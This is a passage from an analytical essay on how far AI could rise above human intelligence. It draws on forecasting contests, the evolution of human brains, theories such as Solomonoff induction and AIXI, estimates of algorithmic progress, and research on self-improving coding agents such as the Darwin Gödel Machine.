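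The last comparison bears most directly on Lawrence's argument. If each extra day of foresight required exponentially more computation, tripling the horizon should have been impossible for people with ordinary brains, some of whom forecast for only a few hours a day. Sotala concluded that they had probably not considered vastly more factors than anyone else. He also cited research suggesting that people can simulate only about three causes and six steps in their heads, whereas computer models can handle thousands of variables.

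These results show that most people are well short of the limit, but they don't show how close the best people are to it. With a score of 0.07, the superforecasters had 86% less error than someone who always answers "50%". Perfect foresight could have improved their score by only 0.07. If they had much room left to improve, most of it was on harder questions or longer horizons than the contest covered.

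Sotala's other two replies don't depend on the contest. The first is that whether something counts as unpredictable depends on what people know, as when meteorology replaced guesswork about the weather. The second is that a system doesn't need to foresee everything if it can react well. A strong chess player can't calculate the whole game from the first move, but still beats a weaker one by responding better to each position.

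### Why a tie with the best forecasters settles little

AI forecasters have since caught up with the best people. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). ForecastBench's researchers also found that AI models had probably caught up with superforecasters.

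A tie could mean that both teams are close to the limit of what anyone can predict, or equally that the bots have matched human skill and both teams are still far from that limit. If the best possible Brier score on a set of questions were 0.10, two teams would tie whether they both scored 0.11 or both scored 0.20, because the contest measures only the difference between them. Nobody knows the best possible score for questions about elections or wars, because nobody knows the true probabilities. Both teams may also be limited by the information available to the public, which better reasoning can't fully replace.

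Two close seasons are too few to tell whether the questions leave room for scores above the human level. If the bots pull ahead in later seasons, there was room, but if they stay tied while improving at other tasks, the questions probably set the limit. Individual skill still made a visible difference in the summer, when four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot.

Some bots may already forecast better than the best people. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting the founder of a forecasting company who said that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. If that was skill, the AI found a great deal that other traders had missed. Alexander believes the founder, but luck is hard to rule out because the people with the most impressive returns are also the most likely to talk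 about them.

### Whether this room carries over to improving AI

A large gain on one task adds little overall when the task is a small part of the work. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve algorithms, had made a matrix-multiplication routine in its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Judging by these figures, the routine had taken up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

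The proven limits don't cap AI performance either. Training a neural network consists largely of matrix multiplications, and the minimum number of steps for each one is now known. But that minimum applies only to the multiplications a training method uses. A better method might need fewer or smaller ones, and the proof doesn't limit that saving.

The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as quickly as possible on fixed hardware, shows how much this kind of change can achieve. By one estimate, the training time fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. This is far more than the Fourier and 3SUM results could save at any realistic size, and people found most of it. Five contributions in the records up to August 2026 were credited to AI, and they accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. The true share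 may be larger, since progress became more regular after September 2025 and Cunningham and Rush think it conceivable that some contestants were using AI without crediting it.

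## What the evolution of human brains shows

The nanoGPT records show what people achieved in seven years of improving one learning system. Evolution improved brains for more than half a billion years, and it is the only process that has produced human-level intelligence from scratch. People who expect a fast takeoff and people who expect a gradual one both cite brain evolution, usually by comparing humans with apes.

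### From apes to people

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six million years ago. Brains in the human line have since grown roughly threefold, according to *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, a study of how people learn and compete in a resource-sharing game. People can now do far more than chimpanzees can, including landing on the Moon. Yudkowsky inferred that the returns to better cognition had not fallen steeply as brains grew.

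A human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, which he took as evidence against some sceptics' view that every equal gain in intelligence takes many times more computing than the last. If they were right, he argued, the step to humans might have needed a brain a hundred times as large, even with better algorithms. He credited most of the difference in intelligence to better algorithms, because evolution can enlarge an organ quickly and would have produced humans much sooner if size were enough.

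His next argument starts from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's supply. If a mutation let a brain do the same work with less energy, and extra thinking brought little benefit, evolution should have shrunk the brain and kept the amount of thinking the same. Brains grew instead, so more thinking must have been worth the energy it used.

Yudkowsky also used the mathematics of selection to argue that many of the mutations that built the human brain must have raised fitness substantially. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes 875 generations to do so. One with a 0.03% advantage has a 0.06% chance and takes 87,500 generations, or more than two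 million years at 25 years per generation. Mutations that helped so little would rarely have spread.

The last two arguments are based on reproductive success, which isn't the same as success in solving problems. If people compete mainly by outwitting one another, a tiny advantage in intelligence may bring a large reproductive advantage. Yudkowsky accepted this for sexual selection, and competition of this kind is one of the two leading explanations for the runaway growth of the human brain. The history is therefore strong evidence against the idea that improving cognition required exponentially more brain tissue, but it can't show that the returns to better cognition stayed constant.

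### Whether people are barely clever enough

Bostrom, in *Science AMA series* (2014), suggested that people are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", because they were the first to fill that niche. The reasoning is that intelligence rose gradually and that a species starts a civilisation soon after it becomes clever enough, so the first species to do so would be barely clever enough.

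The second premise is doubtful. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. It arose independently in places as far apart as the Middle East, China, New Guinea and Mexico, among peoples some of whom had been separated for 50,000 years. Presumably humans were able to farm before these peoples separated, and climate, small populations or missing knowledge delayed it. People could have become somewhat more intelligent than farming required in the meantime.

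A weaker version of the argument still holds, because even 300,000 years is short compared with six million. People are probably not far above the minimum intelligence that civilisation requires. Evolution did not have to approach any limit before civilisation could begin, which removes one reason for thinking that people are near the maximum, though it is not direct evidence of where the maximum is.

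### Culture and individual brains

For about 96% of its history, our species lived by hunting and gathering, with brains about as large as today's. Most of the practical gap between people and apes developed after that, as knowledge accumulated. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their dominance to this accumulation more than to individual brainpower. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in 1861 beside an Australian creek where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate a local plant called nardoo but had not learned how to prepare it safely.

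In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested the related idea that people differ from apes mainly in skills for learning from others. They gave the same 16 tasks to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or using a tool. The other six were social, such as following a gaze or copying a solution. *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007) describes one social task in which an experimenter showed how to get food out of a tube. The children copied the method, while the apes bit the tube and tried to break it.

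| Group | Correct on physical tasks | Correct on social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The social gap is large, although the apes were at a disadvantage because the experimenter was human. The tie on physical tasks is harder to interpret. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, whereas the children's brains still had years of development ahead. The tests may also be too coarse to detect differences in general intelligence. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes.

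Skill at social learning may also raise individual intelligence. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo animals from two closely related species living in similar conditions. Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean ones. Evolution may have improved Sumatran orangutans' general learning ability because they had more to learn from one another.

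Culture can also magnify the effect of a small change in the brain. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill lasts for 1/(1 − p) generations on average. That is 10 generations at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A modest improvement in copying could therefore let knowledge accumulate where it had previously been lost.

If that happened, much of the human advantage was a one-time gain from starting to accumulate knowledge, and a larger or better brain would not necessarily bring another. Yudkowsky took this objection seriously but replied that chimpanzees who could pass on everything they knew would still never understand linear algebra. He added that people may have crossed only a small part of the threshold, since they can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another. He admitted that this first small part might bring most of the benefit, but the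 printing press suggests that later improvements in sharing knowledge can also bring large benefits.

AI has already had much of this one-time gain, because developers train language models on the written record from the start. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* adds that nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died, so each new brain had to start afresh. A jump was bound to follow once culture could carry lessons across generations, but AI training has no similar loss to fix. This is a good reason not to expect the same jump again, though a different one is still possible, perhaps from AI systems that share what they have learned more fully than people can.

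### A change in what evolution selected for

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave another reason why the jump might not recur. He argued that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the accumulation of culture. Evolution acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge, and it doesn't favor skills that will only matter many generations later. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology could therefore have gone unused for a long time. AI developers select for usefulness throughout development, so Christiano expected them to find such changes early and make smoother progress.

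The argument depends on developers not overlooking simple improvements themselves. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives only 30% confidence that people will keep pursuing every simple and powerful change to their AI systems. It points out that the field dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. Developers also train systems on whatever they can easily measure, and may miss an ability that matters more. Researchers could have reached the recent 3SUM result decades earlier with known techniques, though its practical gain was tiny. Deliberate search makes long oversights less likely but does not rule them out.

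Christiano's argument concerns how suddenly AI might improve, but it also supports the view that there is a lot of room for improvement beyond human intelligence. If evolution produced scientists without ever selecting for skill at science, a process that did select for it should be able to produce better scientists.

### Neurons and brain volume

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues count neurons by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei in samples of the liquid. They found that the human brain is close to an enlarged version of an ordinary primate brain.

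| Species | Brain weight | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Rhesus macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion |
| Chimpanzee | about 390 g | about 28 billion (estimated from brain size) |
| Human | 1,500 g | 86 billion |
| African elephant | 4,600 g | 257 billion |
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion |

The total number of neurons in a brain matters less for intelligence than where they are and how they connect. People have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, but elephants have three times as many as people. About 98% of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex has fewer than 6 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in a person's.

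People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests, on average. In 2013 Yudkowsky put the correlation at about 0.3. In 2022 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people, and most reasonable methods gave a correlation in the mid-0.20s. At 0.25, brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so people whose brains are one standard deviation (about 10%) larger than average would score just under 4 points higher on average. Childhood nutrition or illness might explain part of this difference, since both can affect brain size and test scores.

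A chimpanzee's brain is about 70% smaller than a human's, a difference of about seven human standard deviations. At just under 4 IQ points per standard deviation, the expected gap would be only about 26 points, far too small to explain the difference in intelligence between the species. A linear extrapolation is unreliable over that distance, but the result fits Yudkowsky's view that better organisation mattered more than size, and Henrich's view that culture did.

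Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár note in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (2010) that brain size also correlates with ability among rats and across species. They take this as evidence that evolution could raise intelligence by adding more of the same structures, which would support the view that intelligence relies on simple principles rather than special tricks.

### What genetic variation implies

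Intelligence varies among people partly because of a very large number of genetic variants with tiny effects. In 2018 Jeanne Savage and colleagues studied about 270,000 people and found 205 regions of the genome linked to intelligence test scores. Many more variants have effects too small to detect in a sample of that size.

This kind of variation implies that no living person is close to the best possible combination. Suppose that scores depended on 1,000 variants whose effects were equal and added up, and that the helpful and unhelpful forms of each were equally common. Everyone carries two copies of each variant, so an average person would have about 1,000 helpful copies out of 2,000.

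standard deviation = √(2,000 × ½ × ½) ≈ 22 copies

Someone with all 2,000 helpful copies would have 1,000 more than the average, or about 45 standard deviations above it. Of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, probably no one has been more than about seven standard deviations above the average by chance alone.

Effects can't keep adding up that far. In 2022, Loïc Yengo and colleagues found about 12,000 genetic variants that affect height. By the same formula, the tallest possible person would be 155 standard deviations, or about nine metres, above average, and no human skeleton could support such a body. Variants that help cognition may also do harm elsewhere or stop helping when combined.

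Animal breeding shows that a trait of this kind can move well outside its original range. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised chickens from a 1957 breeding line and a 2005 commercial line on the same feed. At eight weeks, the 1957 birds weighed 0.9 kilograms and the 2005 birds weighed 4.2. The faster growth came with weaker legs and hearts, but the old range of weights was clearly not a limit. The range of human intelligence probably isn't one either, although genetics can't show how far beyond it a brain could go.

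### Intelligence in other lineages

Only humans have reached human-level intelligence, but several other species have become clever independently. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, trace these lineages back to the ancestors they share with humans. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. The elephant lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago, and the lineage of crows and ravens about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

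Ravens have less than a tenth as many neurons as chimpanzees, yet they perform much like great apes on the tests that Herrmann and colleagues designed. This is partly a reason to be cautious about the tests, but it also suggests that evolution can fit a lot of ability into a small brain.

Convergent evolution, the independent appearance of the same trait in several lineages, is evidence that the trait isn't very hard to evolve. Complex learning therefore seems fairly easy to evolve from a simple nervous system. But all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so a lucky accident in the first nervous systems could have helped them all. The evidence is also limited because none of them reached the human level. A crow's brain may work in a way that doesn't scale up, just as a chess program's methods don't extend to conversation. Humans may also have prevented other species from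 reaching that level by occupying the niche and wiping out their own closest relatives.

### Why our own existence proves little

Human evolution raises a further problem. Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or it might take so much luck that it evolves on only one planet in 10^1000. In both cases, everyone who asks how likely it is to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

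How much it matters depends on an unsettled question about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. Heads creates ten people and tails creates a thousand. Someone who wakes up knowing only this has to judge how likely each result is. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were chosen at random from the observers who exist, so heads and tails remain equally likely. Under the self-indication assumption, they also treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers, so tails becomes 100 times as likely as heads.

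Under the self-indication assumption, someone who starts out thinking that easy and hard evolution are equally likely should come to consider easy evolution 10^1000 times as likely. A shift that large would overwhelm almost any contrary evidence, and Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will find this objectionable. Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence leaves the odds unchanged, so only other evidence can change them. Convergent evolution is useful evidence here because nothing guarantees that observers will share their planet with other intelligent animals, such as crows.

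The timing of evolution also helps. Call a step hard if it would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. If intelligence needs n hard steps in sequence, the planets that succeed will usually do so late. Among those planets, the share that finish with at least L years left out of T is

((T − L) / T)^n

Earth can support life for about 5.5 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain, so about 80% of that time has passed. With seven hard steps, only 0.8^7, or 21%, of the planets that complete every step would do so this early. With 20 steps, the figure would be about 1%. A few hard steps are therefore quite possible, but hundreds are not.

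In the same model, hard steps occur at roughly random times, regardless of their difficulty. If the last of seven hard steps happened recently, the chance that any of the other six occurred within the last six million years is less than 1%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step has occurred since the human and chimpanzee lines split. Yudkowsky thinks even one is implausible in so short a time, though the wait for it could have begun earlier, when the first animals became as clever as apes.

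### Headroom above people

The evolution of human brains gives several reasons to expect that intelligence can rise above the human level. Brains were limited by what an ancestral body could feed and give birth to, and they were selected for survival, not for research. Salamon and colleagues point out that people are excellent at seeing and navigating but struggle with long mental arithmetic, which their ancestors never needed. Programming and AI research are equally recent, so brains are unlikely to be well adapted to them. Together with the unused genetic variation, this makes it very unlikely that people are near the best possible at improving AI. However, the evidence would look much the same whether the remaining gain were tenfold or a billionfold, so it can't be used to measure that gain.

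### Difficulty for engineers

A step that was hard for evolution may be easy for an engineer. Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel, which evolution has rarely produced because a half-formed wheel is useless. Engineers can plan the whole wheel before they build it.

Simulating evolution's search would be infeasible. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10^25 neurons have been active at any time for a billion years. If simulating each neuron takes 1,000 operations a second, repeating the process within one year would take 10^37 operations a second, over 10^16 times the peak speed of the 100-megawatt Rubin site. Developers have reached present AI abilities with training runs of roughly 10^27 operations, about 17 orders of magnitude fewer than simulating evolution would take. This comparison overstates the developers' efficiency, because their models learned from text written by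 people, whose brains had already evolved.

Yudkowsky would be astonished if engineers who needed 80 years to build an AI as capable as *Homo erectus* needed another 90 to match *Homo sapiens*, because evolution covered that distance quickly and most of the brain was already in place. AI has developed in a different order, with language models writing essays before robots could match an ape's dexterity, so distances between species are a poor guide to distances between AI systems. The evolutionary record is still evidence against a steep rise in difficulty between apes and people. But no species has exceeded human intelligence, so the record doesn't show how difficulty changes above the human level, where a takeoff would happen.

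## Whether theories of intelligence can be turned into better systems

How hard it is to improve on human intelligence depends partly on what Salamon and colleagues named the "intelligibility of intelligence". Intelligibility is high if general intelligence has a compact theory, as much of physics does, and low if intelligence has to be a patchwork of special cases.

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, expected a compact theory of intelligence. He said that human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the project coming after the conceptual breakthroughs. On this view, finding the theory would be most of the work, and a modest engineering effort would then turn it into a machine. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped found evolutionary psychology, instead compared the mind to a Swiss army knife, a set of separate tools that evolution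 added to solve particular problems.

If McCarthy was right, a system that lacks one key principle might do badly at almost everything until somebody supplies it, and then do well at almost everything. Human-level AI would come from a breakthrough, with little warning, because earlier systems would give few signs of how close it was. A superhuman system would probably be better than people at finding such principles, and each new one could improve all its abilities at once, including its ability to find the next. Salamon and colleagues therefore expected such a system to have a large advantage over people in designing AI, and its intelligence to rise rather suddenly. They also thought people might understand a design of this kind well enough to show that it was safe.

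If Cosmides and Tooby were right that general intelligence needs many separate mechanisms, progress should be gradual. If there were 1,000 mechanisms, for example, doubling the quality of one would leave the other 999 unchanged, and a superhuman system would have to do the same piecemeal work as people, only faster. Developers would rely on black boxes and on tricks copied from the brain, and the resulting systems would be too complicated to prove safe.

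Salamon and colleagues thought the evidence in 2010 modestly favoured high intelligibility. AI's development since then fits neither view well. Abilities rose over years as developers added computing power, and the resulting systems are black boxes, as low intelligibility would predict. But a single general design now handles language, code and images, which would be surprising if intelligence were a collection of specialised tools.

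### Optimal theories that nobody can run

Compact theories of intelligence already exist on paper. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff published a theory of prediction now known as Solomonoff induction.

1. Consider every program a computer could run.
2. Discard the programs whose output contradicts the data seen so far.
3. Give each remaining program a weight of 2^(−length), with its length in bits, so that every extra bit halves the weight.
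4. Predict the next item by a weighted vote.

Suppose the data so far are 0101010101. One program, 20 bits long, repeats "01" forever. Another, 30 bits long, prints those ten digits and then only 1s. The shorter program has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one, so the combined prediction strongly favours 0 as the next digit. The predictions converge on the correct ones for data generated by any computable process.

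Marcus Hutter extended this theory from prediction to action. His ideal agent, AIXI, uses Solomonoff's weights to predict the results of each possible course of action, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, AIXI has no adjustable parameters and assumes only that its environment follows some computable probability distribution. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), treats this kind of agent as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence.

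General-purpose learning algorithms of this type fit into 100 lines of Python, as Salamon and colleagues point out, but they need infinite computing power. No general method can tell whether a program that has not yet produced output will do so later or run forever. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that a computer could approximate a nearly optimal version of AIXI through a series of guesses that eventually settles, although nobody watching could be sure that it had settled.

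A version with fixed limits is computable but still far too slow to use. It considers only programs up to a certain length, but may have to run all of them before every action. With a limit of 100 bits, about 12 characters of text, there could be 10^30 programs. The 100-megawatt Rubin site would need 57 years to perform one operation for each. Researchers have run a much cruder approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, which learned only small games such as a simplified poker. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) described such approximations as promising, but this one did not lead to a competitive general system.

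Hutter also designed a method for finding fast programs. His search algorithm goes through all possible proofs in order of length, looking for proofs that some program solves the given problem within a stated time. Meanwhile, it spends most of its effort running the program with the best proven time. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the limit on its total running time for an input x:

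total time ≤ 5 t(x) + d × (time needed to calculate t(x)) + c

Here t(x) is a proven limit on the running time of the fastest program that provably solves the problem. The number d doubles with every extra bit in that program, and c at least doubles with every extra bit in the proof. Neither depends on x, so for large enough inputs the method takes only about five times as long as the best provable program, provided t(x) is quick to calculate. But if the shortest proof is 1,000 bits long, about 125 characters of text, c is more than 10^302 steps, and no computer will ever process an input large enough to make that negligible.

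AIXI and Hutter's search show that a correct theory can be short and still be almost useless to an engineer. They don't settle how intelligible intelligence is, because the definition concerns efficient algorithms, and these theories are general because they ignore efficiency.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The No Free Lunch theorems show that no learner is best in every possible world. David Wolpert and William Macready published them for optimisation in 1997, and there are also versions for learning. Suppose all 16 sequences of four binary digits are equally likely and a learner has seen 000. The last digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so any way of guessing it is right half the time. One learner can outperform another only if its assumptions fit the world better.

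Solomonoff induction does well because it assumes that simple explanations are more likely. A usable program therefore needs assumptions as well as a method, but the theorems don't show how many. McCarthy's compact theory might need only one, such as a preference for simplicity, while the Swiss army knife might need thousands, about things such as faces, grammar and falling objects. Salamon and colleagues concluded, more usefully, that if one kind of intelligence works for many tasks, those tasks must share some regularities.

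Manuel Blum's speedup theorem of 1967 shows that some problems have no fastest program. For any program that solves such a problem, another is much faster on all but a finite number of inputs. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Hutter's own account of his search method, adds that these ever-faster programs also get longer and that no procedure can generate the whole sequence. Hutter avoided this difficulty by considering only programs that come with a proof of correctness and a proven time limit.

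Blum's theorem means that even a complete theory of intelligence might not lead to a single best design. Salamon and colleagues extended the idea, suggesting that some physical processes may be computationally irreducible. But Blum constructed his problems specially for the proof, and they bear little resemblance to the tasks an AI researcher faces. The theorem rules out a perfect optimiser for all problems, but a system could fall far short of that and still be better than people at designing AI.

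### When theory led and when practice led

Theory has sometimes improved real systems directly. Training a neural network requires choosing settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters. The best settings for a small network are often wrong for a large one, and Greg Yang and colleagues found out why by analysing infinitely wide networks. Each unit adds up signals from all the units in the layer below. If every connection changes by a similar amount in a helpful direction, a layer ten times as wide changes its output ten times as much. With the usual training method, the learning rate for those connections should therefore be a tenth as large.

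In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang and colleagues used such rules to tune a model with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results for a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as the training.

Rules for balancing a model's size against its data, such as the Chinchilla formula, are a weaker kind of theory because researchers fitted them to experiments rather than deriving them. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, then at OpenAI, and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in computing power to make models larger. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat an earlier DeepMind model that was four times its size and had used about as much computing power.

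Kaplan's rule was misleading partly because it was fitted to small models and did not count all their parameters, yet it looked just as precise as the rule that replaced it. A formula fitted to small experiments can save researchers a lot of trial and error, but it can also mislead a whole field until someone tests it at a larger scale.

In other cases, practice came before theory. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 mainly for translation, and valued it partly because it could process a whole sentence in parallel. No theory had predicted how much its advantage would grow with scale. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer, one of its inventors, tested several small changes to its internal layers and found some that helped. He offered no explanation and credited their success to "divine benevolence". One of those changes is now standard in language models.

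### Where the gains in efficiency came from

If intelligence were a patchwork, we would expect many small improvements to account for most progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which changes were responsible.

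Researchers removed components from a small Transformer and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates gave a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the type of network that preceded the Transformer, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

Scale explained the rest. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a moderate level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this growing gap to 2023 training budgets, with the following results.

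| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| From Kaplan's scaling rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the smaller changes they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. For training runs of 10^16 operations, which is tiny by current standards, all the changes together produced only about a 20-fold gain.

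These figures depend on a long extrapolation, because the largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. Varying the difference between the two scaling curves by 25% alters the totals, but the two large changes still account for most of the gain. The reconstruction also falls short of the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5, and better data or many small improvements might explain the gap. Genewein and colleagues attribute most efficiency gains to many incremental changes. Researchers did make many such changes, but Gundlach and colleagues' experiments are more direct evidence of how much each one contributed.

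Better data may have mattered more than any later change to models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using a typical public recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their comparison starts after the invention of the Transformer, so it does not contradict the table. Larger models may gain less from careful data selection, and much of the value of newer recipes is that they make larger training runs possible. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers both better data and a handful of changes that help at large scale to be plausible explanations.

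Selecting training data requires little theory. One recent collection was made by filtering the web with a classifier trained to predict which texts would improve a model's results. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted that automated researchers could make many improvements of this kind just by training models on different data and comparing the results.

The Transformer's large share fits the idea that a few breakthroughs matter most, but its advantage grew over several years as training budgets grew, rather than in a sudden jump. An idea that looks modest in a small test may be very valuable at a larger scale, and Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some useful ideas make small models worse. A system that understood why methods scale could recognise such ideas early, while even a very clever system without that understanding would need large tests to find them.

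### Proving that a change helps, or trying it

The Gödel machine is a design for self-improvement through theory. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that contains a problem solver, a proof search, and axioms about its hardware, code, environment and goal. The program changes itself in three steps.

1. It generates possible rewrites of its own code, along with attempted proofs about them.
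2. It looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now would serve its goal better than leaving the code unchanged.
3. If it finds one, it makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the search for proofs.

If the program leaves its code unchanged, it can keep searching for something better. A proof that it should switch now therefore also proves that waiting for another rewrite isn't worthwhile. In this sense, each change is the best one available, given the axioms and the way the search began.

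Some changes would be easy to justify, such as spending a few seconds to double the speed of a routine that the program uses constantly. But Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, so the machine must ignore improvements whose value it can't prove, however good they are.

A more practical problem is that nobody can write the axioms for most useful changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of a programming assistant that gains an extra tool for testing code. The tool might help or confuse the assistant, depending on the underlying language model's training. AI systems have become very good at formal proof, but that skill doesn't supply axioms about how a language model will behave.

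The Darwin Gödel Machine uses trials instead of proofs. It starts with one programming agent, a language model plus the software that gives it tools and instructions, and then repeats a cycle.

1. It picks an agent from its archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants.
2. The agent studies records of its own performance, proposes an improvement and edits its own software.
3. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks.
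4. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

Keeping weaker versions was useful, because the ancestors of the best agent included two that scored below their own parents. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The machine's changes included more precise ways to edit files and a method of making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. The changes also raised the score of a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19% to 59.5% on SWE-bench.

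Each run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The machine changed only the software around the language model, and people wrote the rules for choosing and keeping agents. Later systems relaxed some of these limits or made better use of each trial. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agents to develop by how well their descendants perform. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this method as an approximation to the original Gödel machine.

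*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) adds comparisons between agents and between tasks. If an agent fails a task that depends on five parts of its software, one of which is faulty, a repair to a randomly chosen part has a one in five chance of picking the faulty one. If the same fault causes a failure on a second task, and the two tasks share only two parts, choosing between those two raises the chance to one in two.

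| System | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot, full set | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 93.2% |

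The Darwin rows come from runs with older language models, so only the Huxley and Mendel rows are comparable with each other. Both of those systems had 200 test attempts and made 24 changes. On SWE-bench, the Mendel machine's lead is three tasks out of 60, which could easily be luck. Its lead on Polyglot is more convincing. The agent it developed on Polyglot also improved on a harder programming test, from 16.7% to 26.7%, while the Huxley machine's agent fell to 13.3%.

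### Better agents and better improvers

A higher score at programming doesn't prove that a system has become better at improving itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, tested this more directly with a version of the Darwin machine that can also edit its procedure for making improvements. It gave itself a lasting memory and began tracking its results. The researchers then moved these procedures from reviewing papers and training simulated robots to marking olympiad mathematics. There, the procedures led to substantial improvements, whereas the original procedure had a median gain of zero in 50 attempts.

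Some of the progress is less impressive than it looks. The score for predicting whether conferences would accept papers rose from 0 to 71%, but the first agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and an existing hand-designed system scored 63%. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues don't regard their results as evidence of self-accelerating improvement.

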